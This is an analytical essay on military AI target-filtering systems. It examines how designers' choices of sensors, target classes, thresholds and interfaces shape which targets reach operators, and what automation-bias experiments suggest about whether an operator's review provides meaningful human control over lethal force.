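# Who controls lethal force when machines filter the targets: designers or operators?

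## Machine-filtered targeting and the question of who decides

Machine-filtered targeting is a military practice in which software searches sensor and intelligence data for possible targets and people review only what the software picks out. This software is called a target-filtering system, or filter. Target classes are the categories its makers want it to recognise, such as "missile launcher" or "suspected fighter". The filter shows people only the candidates that score above a set threshold.

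The operator is the analyst or officer who looks at the candidate targets. The commander who authorises the attack is usually someone else. The designers are the engineers who build the software, the people who label the images it learns from, the programme office that orders it, and the staff who set it up for a given campaign. Scholars, soldiers and campaigners disagree about which of these people controls the use of lethal force. Most of them argue in terms of meaningful human control, the demand that people, not machines, decide on the use of force and have enough information, time and power to make that decision themselves.

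### From data to attack

Military staffs use "targeting" to mean a long process of desk work with a strike near the end, while news reports usually use the word to mean the strike itself. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes NATO's six-phase targeting cycle, drawing on alliance doctrine and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences. In the first phase, the commander of the joint force turns political aims into military tasks. In the second, target development, staff study how the enemy's systems fit together and pick out candidate targets. They vet each candidate by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the target does what they believe it does. They also validate it against the commander's aims, the rules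 of engagement and the law. The land, air, sea and special forces components nominate the candidates that pass, a board of advisers discusses them, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each. In the third phase, staff match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units, which plan and carry out the attacks in the fifth. Staff assess the results in the sixth. The phases overlap and loop back, and staff follow the same steps faster when a target turns up at short notice.

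Nobody fires a weapon before the fifth phase of targeting. Most of the work comes earlier and is done by intelligence staff. One Pentagon specialist whom Ekelhof interviewed estimated that they do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

A filter goes in near the start, where analysts used to review the raw footage. This can reverse the order of checking and nomination. In the NATO cycle, people vet and validate a candidate before anyone nominates it. When software does the nominating, the candidate is already on a list when an operator first checks it. The simplified sequence is then: sensors and intelligence services collect data, the filter nominates a candidate, an operator reviews it, someone with the authority approves it as a target, and a unit attacks.

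Armed forces put software in that position because they had far more data than their people could examine. One person watching nonstop would have needed 24 years to get through the drone video from 2008 alone. Hundreds of young service members watched the feeds live, with at least three technicians per feed, but could process only 10 to 15 percent of the data. They spent 80 percent of their time on chores like counting objects and typing the counts into spreadsheets. In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven to automate the first pass over drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of footage by 2019, which would take about 450 years to watch nonstop. General Jack Shanahan, who was responsible for finding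 Maven's technology, told Ekelhof that there would never be enough people to meet the demand.

A second motive for a faster first pass, besides reducing drudgery, was to produce more targets. Ekelhof writes that NATO members had overestimated how many targets they could prepare, and that their lists ran out within days or weeks in the Balkan wars of the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011, and later against Islamic State.

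Before machine filtering, most of the data went unprocessed, so whoever decided which feeds to staff also roughly determined what analysts could find. A filter makes that kind of choice more fine-grained and systematic. For example, one American intelligence project aimed to alert analysts whenever mobile missile launchers moved from a harmless posture to a threatening one, which required someone to first train the program to recognize what was normal.

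### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A filter is one kind of AI decision-support system (AI-DSS), software that analyses, recommends or predicts for a human decision-maker but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The technical difference between the two can be small. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) uses the example of sensor-fused artillery shells, which already exist. These shells search an area that a commander has chosen and strike the first object that matches a programmed description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. That description is the weapon's target profile, and if the profile uses heat alone, a tractor or a school bus could match it. If the same sensor and description were used only to send a picture to an operator,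 the system would be a filter.

A 2011 doctrine note from Britain's Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that looks for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between two kinds of decision-support system. Some process intelligence, such as by translating intercepted speech or merging satellite and radar data into one picture. Others nominate targets. Systems that process intelligence take over analytical work but need not displace human judgement about whom to strike. With systems that nominate targets, people may hand over the morally serious task of deciding who might live or die. According to the paper,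 autonomous weapons are less prone to this problem but bring other dangers, because they can act without human input and sometimes without oversight.

Diplomats and campaigners nevertheless spent a decade focusing mostly on the weapons. One reason is that talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, and a weapons treaty is an awkward place to discuss intelligence software. Ekelhof gives another reason. People classed such software as "supporting", and assumed that if it only supports a human decision, a human remains accountable and will catch the machine's mistakes. Ekelhof thought this assumption unsafe, because technology that determines what data people see may shape an attack as much as technology that releases the weapon, possibly more.

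Reports from the wars in Ukraine and Gaza later extended the debate to decision support systems. Nadibaidze and colleagues write that people using these systems remain, in principle, the ultimate decision-makers, free to select, authorise or veto targets. The worry is that people under pressure will approve the software's suggestions with little scrutiny. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", which assumes that the software strengthens the human role.

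A conference of the convention ended in November 2026, still without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", Løvold (2026) reported from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. In response to the result, the director of the campaign Stop Killer Robots did include "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies that need binding rules.

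### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group whose *Killer Robots* (2013) criticised British policy. A minister had told parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Under the ministry's doctrine note, however, an aircraft that chose and attacked targets alone could be entirely legal if its control system properly assessed the legal principles. The group wanted to know what the minister's promise meant, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

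It listed the minimum requirements for this. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the aims and likely effects of the attack, and why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group also remarked that somebody would always set some of an autonomous weapon's parameters, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control". The paper was about weapons, but both points apply to filters almost unchanged.

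Seven months later, Article 36 sent the treaty delegates in Geneva a memo with an example that people still use. Someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but has no meaningful control. Article 36 also asked how far computer programming can operate as a form of human control, but left the question open.

By May 2014 many states had welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. The institute thought the idea appealing even without a precise definition, because governments could use it with little technical knowledge and without predicting how the technology would develop. It also noticed that speakers had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether people were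 to control each attack, the weapon, or only certain functions of the weapon. Some already held that good design could provide enough control without a person in the loop for each attack.

*A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) shows that states can endorse the phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Three hypothetical states could vote for the same text even if State X requires informed human approval of every action a weapon takes, State Y requires only that an operator can watch and veto, and State Z considers the original programming enough. Crootof counts this as a possible strength, since states often agree on a loose principle first and work out its content later, as they did when they accepted a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. Richard Moyes of Article 36 also acknowledged that the phrase was loose. His 2016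 paper with Roff, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treats "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needs a definition.

Several people tried to supply one, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who proposed a five-level scale of human control, and the group itself tried in later proposals. Ten years on, Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks the vagueness that won the phrase its supporters now keeps them from agreeing on anything. The phrase can be read to require a human hand on the trigger, or only that an engineer exercise a degree of control by coding part of the targeting function during development, after which the weapon operates on its own in battle.

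### Influence, judgement and responsibility

Some scholars now make the relocation argument, which holds that when a machine filters the targets, the real judgement lies with its designers. They argue that an operator who sees only machine-selected targets can approve or reject those but cannot find the ones the filter left out. On this view, the designers settled who could come up for attack when they chose the data sources, the target classes and the threshold.

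On the view that human review is enough, a person who can examine and reject each target the filter proposes keeps meaningful control, whoever drew up the list, because no attack follows until that person has examined the target and accepted it.

People in this dispute often say "control" when they mean causal influence, judgement or responsibility. A person has causal influence over who is attacked if a different choice by that person would have led to different targets. Judgement means considering a particular target on the facts available at the time and deciding whether attacking it is right. Responsibility means having to answer for the attack afterwards, to a superior, a court or the public.

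An invented case shows how setting the filter, approving a target and answering for the attack can fall to different people. An engineer lowers a filter's threshold for the class "rocket launcher" from 0.80 to 0.65 because the earlier setting missed too many launchers. Six months later, the filter gives a lorry on a farm track a score of 0.71 and shows it to an operator. The operator studies two minutes of video, mistakes long irrigation pipes on the lorry for launch rails, and approves it as a target. A standing order lets operators send approved launchers in that district straight to a drone crew. The commander who signed the order is asleep at the time, but under this army's rules answers for every attack made under it.

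The engineer had influence, since the lorry would not have appeared on the screen with a threshold of 0.80. But the engineer did not know this lorry existed and made no judgement about it. The operator judged it and got it wrong. Under the rules, the commander is responsible, despite having neither set the threshold nor seen the video. One may well think the rules unfair and want the operator or the engineer to answer as well. The law also has its own requirements, beginning with the attackers' duty to verify their targets. Assigning responsibility differently would not change who set the threshold or who looked at the video.

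Crootof points out that a commander who sets the rules of engagement, a commander who orders an attack and a soldier who carries it out each exercise a different kind of control. Roff and Moyes would place primary accountability on those whose actions most directly tie the system together, and wider accountability on the organisations that produce it. Ekelhof expects each step in the targeting process to limit the steps after it, so superiors or developers may bear more of the responsibility, or nobody may bear it.

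The farmer who ordered the pipe and the driver who chose the track both influenced the attack, but nobody would say that either of them controlled it. It is harder to say whether the engineer did. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), observes that people may make broad, "policy-like" decisions and rely on software to carry them out against individual targets. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 was such a decision. The engineer accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed launchers, and did so for every vehicle the filter would ever score, including one carrying pipe.

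## What is decided before an operator sees a target: sources, classes and thresholds

The engineer who lowered the threshold to 0.65 made one of the last choices before the lorry appeared on the operator's screen. Other people had already sent a drone over the district, made "rocket launcher" a target class, gathered pictures of launchers, and built the model that turns a picture into a score. Someone had also decided to give the operator two minutes of video rather than, for example, a record of the lorry's movements that week.

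### Who counts as a designer

People in several different jobs develop a military system, although diplomats often speak of "the developer" as if one person had built it. Afina (2024) describes these jobs in *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on the law and the making of targeting software. Some people collect, label and process data. Others plan the program and write its code, train it, or test it against benchmarks. The armed forces that buy the program, and sometimes its future users, help decide what problem it should solve and how to measure success, but they may lack the technical knowledge to do more. Afina also counts programmers who never dealt with an army but published code openly that military contractors then built on. Google's contribution to Project Maven, for example, included tools from TensorFlow, its freely available machine-learning library. For some systems,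 nobody could trace everyone who contributed.

The staff who configure a filter for a campaign may choose its feeds and algorithms, and they can be the same people who later review its nominations. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people who worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps to develop Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. At least 21 software companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments, teaching them the software and collecting their complaints. The software lets users select the algorithms that process their data. A soldier who selects a vehicle detector and later reviews its nominations has acted as both designer and operator, so the two terms describe roles better than groups of people.

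### Which data the filter gets

A filter can score only what a sensor has recorded. Commanders and intelligence staff choose where to fly drones, which areas to photograph from space and whose calls to intercept, and they tend to choose places where they already expect the enemy. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that prejudice can already influence where, and against whom, an army uses such a system. The programme office and its engineers then choose which of the feeds the software can read.

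Surveillance has gaps even in a well-watched district. *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), a post by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war institute, lists some ordinary ones. Satellite images come at intervals, drones have to land to recharge, and heavy rain interrupts voice recordings. If a satellite passes every six hours, a launcher can arrive after one pass, stay for most of the day's fighting and leave before the next without appearing in the data. A launcher can also stay on the list at a crossroads it left at dawn. Somebody therefore has to choose whether the filter drops a candidate after one hour or after twelve.

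Collection is fairly easy to change in the field, because a commander can redirect a drone. Connecting a new kind of sensor takes engineers, but it need not mean rebuilding the software. Probasco writes that in an exercise in October 2021, several American services and commands connected their own software and hardware to Maven Smart System. By 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A person reviewing a target probably could not keep in mind how old and how patchy each source is. Afina sees some advantage in combining sources, because the assumptions behind a nomination then come from more than one place, but adds that investigators may find it harder to trace an error.

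### Which classes it looks for

The programme office and intelligence staff usually decide what the filter should recognise. The first Maven algorithm, which went to the Middle East in December 2017, picked out people, vehicles and types of building, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Those classes describe what a thing looks like and leave an analyst to work out whether it is military. A class such as "suspected fighter" differs because it already includes that judgement.

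To build a class like that, somebody has to define what identifies a fighter. Afina goes through the legal questions about a person on the screen: whether they are a fighter, whether a fighter is wounded or surrendering and therefore protected, and whether the person is a medic, a chaplain or a civilian taking part in the fighting. Software can only infer the answers from signs that a sensor can detect, such as a uniform, a lack of movement, a posture of surrender or an emblem. Any of these signs can fail. Fighters in civil wars often hide who they are, and a model trained to recognise the red cross may not recognise a red crescent.

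Phone records and group behaviour are even less reliable signs. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine designers who treat prepaid phone cards as evidence of enemy status, although migrant workers use them heavily. They also imagine designers who treat any group of armed men as a target, although the men may be hunting or celebrating. They think the danger is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the target class then has to rest on assumptions about how the enemy behaves.

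Afina does not think this makes such classes unlawful. People who choose targets without software also rely on assumptions, and Afina asks designers to find theirs, tell users about them and reduce the risk of harm. But an analyst who distrusts prepaid phones applies the hunch to one case at a time and may drop it when a colleague objects, whereas a hunch that designers build into a class applies to every phone in the data.

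Once a class is named, labellers go through pictures and mark which ones contain a member of it. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that thousands of people helped label and sort data for Maven. Labellers need instructions for doubtful cases, such as an army ambulance or a pickup with an empty gun mount. Whoever writes those instructions, who need not be senior, decides what the class includes.

The choice of training images matters too. Blanchard and Bruun write that a self-driving car trained on London streets will drive best in London. In their military example, the designers of software meant to spot protected buildings treat Western churches as typical of civilian architecture everywhere.

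Operators cannot add a class by themselves, because that takes new pictures, labels and training. They can complain, and sometimes this works quickly. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it across different conditions. The corps ran its development in 90-day cycles, each tied to an exercise. Some operators also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. But they could react only to errors they noticed, and the screen shows false alarms but not missed launchers.

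### How a candidate gets its score

Older decision-support software follows rules. Nadibaidze and colleagues mention programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always give the same answer for the same numbers. A rule-based filter could give a vehicle one point for being longer than nine metres, one for a hot engine and one for standing off the road. Its designers would have picked every criterion, and they could explain any nomination by listing the points the vehicle scored.

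A learned filter instead bases its scores on examples. Engineers start with a model, a long formula containing perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it a picture labelled 1 for a launcher or 0 for anything else, and it produces a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares the score with the label and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of labelled pictures. The engineers then apply the finished formula to new pictures, and the filter compares each score with the threshold.

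Engineers choose the pictures, the labels, the form of the model and the kind of error that training should reduce, but nobody writes down what a launcher looks like. The model's working criteria form in its weights during training. Suppose most of the launcher pictures came from one desert base. The model may then give higher scores to objects on sandy ground, which no designer intended. The lorry on the farm track may have scored 0.71 because of the long parallel lines on its back, or because of the track. The model's designers may be unable to say which, since tracing how a neural network reached a result is difficult and sometimes impossible, as Klonowska writes in the Lieber Institute post.

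An operator who is shown a picture of a target can look at it and disagree with the machine. Scores for people may come from patterns of behaviour, which give the operator much less to look at. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone records, including their travel and contacts, and a high score marked a suspected courier for a terrorist group. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that such programs were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets. Still, an analyst who received a name and a high score could not have checked the score by looking at a photograph.

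Large language models put some of the criteria even further beyond the military designers' control. CSIS reports that a former chief technology officer of Maven said these models can take in thousands of detections from image software and find patterns across time. Companies train them for general use on web text, books and code. The training also relies on human raters whose feedback varies with their backgrounds, according to Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* (2026). A programme office that buys such a model therefore also gets criteria that neither it nor the company chose individually.

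This complicates the relocation argument. When scores are learned, designers fix some of the criteria without knowing what they are. They may still be at fault, because they chose to use a learned model and could have tested it on lorries carrying pipe.

### Where the threshold goes

Engineers typically pick a threshold by running the filter on test pictures whose contents they already know. At each setting, they count how many launchers it finds and how many other vehicles it flags. Lowering the threshold can only raise these counts or leave them unchanged. The best setting depends on how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with suspecting a farmer, which the tests don't measure. Companies often make this choice. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) list decision thresholds among the industry choices that affect whether an army can comply with the law of war.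 They also looked at the websites and recruitment pages of firms including Anduril, Palantir and Lockheed Martin, and found that references to that law were largely absent.

Armies have long set their own cut-offs. American artillery staffs write target selection standards, which state how accurate and how recent a reported location must be before anyone attacks it. A report that falls short counts only as a sign that a target may be there. Officers can read these standards and argue about them, which is harder to do with a threshold of 0.65. A policy note from HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, addresses this kind of change, in which numbers replace the reasoning in words that targeting staffs have relied on. A colleague can find much more to dispute in an analyst's note such as "long vehicle, seen once in poor light, could be farm machinery" than in a score of 0.71.

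A threshold is technically the easiest setting to change. Changing it requires no new pictures or retraining, so staff in the field could do it in seconds if the software allowed it. They could adjust it for a district full of tractors, but a commander short of targets could also lower it until more appeared.

Whoever sets the threshold has to rely on test results. Accuracy and confidence figures describe a controlled environment, as Klonowska notes in the Lieber Institute post, and a filter may do worse on a changing battlefield. Shoker and Dorsey would therefore test the model together with its data, its interface, its operators and the pace of their work. A filter that passes a static test may behave very differently in an office where people have seconds to review each of thousands of outputs.

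### What the operator gets to see

Designers choose which candidates go on the list and what goes into the file on each one. In Maven Smart System, as CSIS describes it, live video shows a detected object inside a yellow box. The user can select the object, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

Small choices about what this screen shows can affect an operator's judgment. If the box appears without a score, a candidate at 0.66 looks the same as one at 0.98. If the file holds the last ten minutes of video but not the ten before, the operator may see men unloading long tubes and miss their earlier stop at a builder's yard. Klonowska suggests in the Lieber Institute post that software offering several courses of action encourages more reflection than software offering one.

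The programme office and the company that builds the interface probably make most of these decisions before an operator sees a target, and security rules settle some of the rest. Probasco writes that Maven Smart System can restrict data and change its interface according to the user's role and clearance. Two people looking at the same vehicle may therefore see different evidence.

The file may also leave out people near the target. Bruun and Bo describe software that estimates whether civilians are present but fails to detect people in wheelchairs because its training data included too few of them. An operator might then read that an occupied street was empty. Designers can also add information about civilians. A Pentagon centre for protecting civilians says it built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven Smart System, and that during an army exercise its tools cut the time needed to validate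 information about civilians by 97 percent. Shoker and Dorsey reply that saving time does not show that the information improved.

Users have seldom taken part in development, so Afina wants designers to give them a "system card", a document listing a program's known assumptions and weaknesses. If developers know that their face recognition works worse on women and people of colour but do not tell users, the users have no reason to take extra care with those groups.

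Operators have more influence over the evidence in a target's file than over which targets are listed. An operator who doubts a nomination can open another feed or, if there is time, request a new drone pass. But the lorry that scored 0.64 fell below the threshold, so the operator has no file on it to check.

### Four sets, and an example with numbers

One can picture all this as four sets, each inside the one before. The largest contains every vehicle present in the district, and inside it are the vehicles that a sensor recorded. Some of those the filter nominated, and some of the nominated ones the operator approved:

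approved ⊆ nominated ⊆ sensed ⊆ present

The people who direct the sensors determine how much of what is present gets sensed. Classes, scores and the threshold then narrow what was sensed to a set of nominated targets, which can be a very small fraction of it. Klonowska's Lieber Institute post describes software that processes thousands of photos and shows analysts only the few in which it recognised a "military missile vehicle". The operator comes last and can reject nominated targets but not add to them. The relocation argument rests on that limit, while the view that review suffices rests on the operator's power to reject every target.

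A filter can nominate a shadow, or a launcher that has since driven away, so some nominated targets may not exist or may no longer be there. Armies also find targets without the filter. A patrol may report a launcher, or an operator may spot one in the background of a video of something else. The operator is then doing what used to be an analyst's job, and how often this happens depends on how much raw data people still look at.

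In an invented example of the last two steps, a district contains 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them military, and sensors have recorded them all. Under setting A, the filter finds 80 percent of the military vehicles and flags 1 percent of the civilian ones. Setting B has a lower threshold, so it finds 90 percent of the military vehicles but flags 3 percent of the civilian ones. One operator has eight hours to review all the nominations.

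| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military vehicles nominated | 40 | 45 |
| Civilian vehicles nominated | about 100 | about 299 |
| All nominations | about 140 | about 344 |
| Minutes for each nomination | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Civilian vehicles approved if the operator rejects 70% of them | about 30 | about 90 |
| Civilian vehicles approved if the operator rejects 90% of them | about 10 | about 30 |
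| Military vehicles the filter misses | 10 | 5 |

Even under A, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, most of the nominations are wrong because 9,950 of the vehicles are civilian. Under B, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones on the list by more than six to one. Going from A to B adds 5 military vehicles and about 199 civilian ones to the list. If the operator rejects 70 percent of the civilian vehicles, about 60 of the extra ones get through, or 12 for each additional military vehicle.

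The operator can undo much of this. An operator who rejects 90 percent of the civilian vehicles under B approves about 30 by mistake, the same number as one who rejects 70 percent under A. In this example, the operator's skill affects wrongful approvals as much as the engineer's threshold does. But the filter misses 10 military vehicles under A and 5 under B, whatever the operator does.

A single accuracy figure would hide most of this. Setting A sorts 98.9 percent of the 10,000 vehicles correctly and setting B 97 percent, but a filter that nominated nothing would score 99.5 percent. Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One, reports about 80 percent accuracy for Maven's first algorithm a week into combat trials. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the American agency that analyses satellite images, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven's successes include improving its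 models to "meet or exceed" human performance. A commander could not work out from either statement how many civilian vehicles to expect on the list.

The example assumes that the filter scores each vehicle once, but a real filter may score the same vehicle in many frames of video and so have many chances to flag it. It also assumes that the operator never rejects a military vehicle, though a person who rejects more civilian lorries would presumably reject some launchers too. Finally, it treats the civilian vehicles on both lists as equally hard to recognise. The extra ones under B have lower scores and might look less like launchers, which would make them easier to reject.

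The example's main assumption is that the operator rejects the same share of civilian vehicles with 1.4 minutes for each nomination as with 3.4. The commander could protect that share by assigning more people, but would need about two and a half operators under B to give each nomination as much time as under A. Real plans suggest that operators will get less time. Army leaders hope that units using Maven Smart System will make a thousand targeting decisions an hour, according to Probasco, and the 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with roughly 20 people. If a cell of that size made a thousand decisions an hour and everyone in it did nothing but review, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If haste cut the rejection rate under B from 70 percent to 50, the operator would approve about 149 civilian vehicles instead of 90.

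## What an operator's review can and cannot correct

An operator with 72 seconds for each nomination might reject nearly all the farm lorries or hardly any, depending on what they can find out in that time and how the army treats operators who reject nominations. Psychologists have studied this kind of problem since the 1990s, often with pilots and students. They call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

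### What happens in a review

An operator's review starts with the file on a candidate target, which appears on a screen and might hold a marked picture or a name, a place and a time. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts interfaces among the means of human control because operators use them to monitor and override a system. She adds that this works only if the interface is usable and the operators have trained on it.

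An operator can most easily check whether the picture shows what the filter nominated. The operator can also check when the picture was taken, look for people nearby, and open a second source such as a patrol report. A nomination based on a score from a person's phone records is much harder to check, because the operator would need the records themselves and someone who knows how people in that district use their phones.

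The operator then approves the candidate, rejects it or puts off the decision. NATO commanders can suspend a candidate until their staff learn more. If a filter's screen offers only "approve" and "reject" buttons, an unsure operator has to press one of them.

The people who design the software partly decide how long an operator's rejection lasts. Suppose the software clears the lorry from the screen after a rejection but nominates it again each time a drone passes. If every operator who sees it has a 90 percent chance of rejecting it, and nobody sees the earlier decisions, the chance that someone has approved it after five passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Software that recorded each rejection and showed the reason to the next operator would remove much of this risk. The record would also give the engineers a labelled picture of a lorry carrying pipe.

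An operator who wants another look at the lorry may have to ask someone else for a drone, because drones are scarce and other units want them. If a new pass takes twenty minutes to arrange and a launcher could drive off in ten, the operator needs to know whether doubt is a good enough reason to let it go, and the commander should decide that in advance.

### Four conditions for a real check

Review is a real check only if the operator has information from outside the filter, enough time, authority to refuse without penalty, and a way to look beyond the filter's list. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets overlapping conditions for meaningful human control, including full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack.

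Without separate information, the operator can only re-examine what the filter has already scored. Pipes that the model classifies as launch rails may well look like launch rails to a person too. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks hostile until somebody looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. A second source helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first's, and the same is true of the reviewer. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), considers software that identifies threats by how people walk and flags a civilian with a disability. An operator who shares the designers' idea of a normal walk will probably not notice the mistake. Greipl therefore doubts that extra time and similar safeguards would be enough.

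An operator needs enough time for the slowest check that the case requires. A few seconds may be enough for a clear picture of an empty field. But if the operator can tell pipes from rails only with a second drone pass, and that pass takes more than five minutes, having five minutes instead of one hardly helps. The operator will still have to guess or refuse.

An operator with a formal right to refuse a target may still be worse off for using it, for example if a commander counts approvals per shift or asks for written reasons only when someone rejects a target. But having to give reasons can be useful. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. This made them less likely to follow bad instructions or to miss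 problems that the computer had not reported, and they performed better overall. To get the same effect, an army would have to ask for reasons for approvals as well as refusals. No rule can remove every risk of refusing, though, because the rejected target may be a real launcher that then fires on the operator's own side.

The fourth condition is a way to look beyond the list. Without it, an operator can correct false alarms but cannot find missed targets. It also makes false alarms easier to recognise. An operator who sees only lorries flagged as suspicious may not know that half the farms in the district are laying irrigation pipe that month, which browsing the ordinary traffic would quickly show.

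### Experiments with wrong advice

Sharkey's case against letting operators simply approve a machine's choice draws on an experiment done for the US Navy in the early 2000s, when it was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. Sharkey cites Cummings's 2006 article for the experiment, but the account is in a different paper, Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

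Sixty-four engineering students at the University of Virginia trained for about an hour and a half and then worked through two problems on paper. In each problem a new target had appeared, and the student used a table of missiles, targets and times remaining to choose which missile to divert to it. In one of the two problems, the table also had symbols showing which missiles a computer formula ranked best. For half of the students, the problem with symbols also included a piece of intelligence that the formula ignored and that made its first choice wrong.

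The students decided faster with the recommendations, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.222; a gap this large would turn up by chance about 22 percent of the time). Students with a wrong recommendation made more mistakes than students with a right one (p = 0.024). That last result is weaker than it looks, because Cummings and Guerlain used a statistical test meant for pairs of answers from the same person, although each student saw the recommendations only once. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra fact to weigh, so their problem may have been harder anyway. All the students chose only which missile to send, not what to attack.

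Cummings and Guerlain took the result as a warning and left the recommendations out of their next prototype. They kept the filter, which listed the missiles that could reach the target, because it applied fixed rules about such things as fuel and warheads. That makes sense for missiles, since you can calculate whether one has enough fuel, but there is no such rule for identifying a "suspected fighter".

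*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a far larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and used features such as the shape of its wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then got advice from what the survey described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right.

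Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for people with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

This measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it shows how willing people were to defer, not how often deferring misled them. Most participants also found the task very hard. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, whereas a trained analyst would hopefully do better than chance.

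In a later experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the comparison group did so 9.0 percent of the time.

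Those percentages combine rounds with good and bad advice. For rounds with bad advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They think West Point's training may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier.

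Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people refuse good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent is probably too high. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easy rounds in which cadets would have had advice from an algorithm (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of 9 conditions ≈ 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

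The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the survey said the source of the advice had "undergone extensive testing and training" and in 4.6 percent when it said the source was still being tested. In the experiment, this description had no connection with whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-placed trust. In an army, a programme office or a company would supply the description.

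Both aircraft experiments had people decide for themselves before they got any advice. A filter's operator sees the picture only with the machine's answer already on it, in a box on the screen. That could well make it harder to disagree, so operators may go along with the machine more often than the cadets did. The stakes in the experiments were also low, since a cadet earned 0.1 percent of the course's points for finishing the survey, whether the answers were right or wrong. Operators who know that people may die might take more care, or the stress might make their judgment worse.

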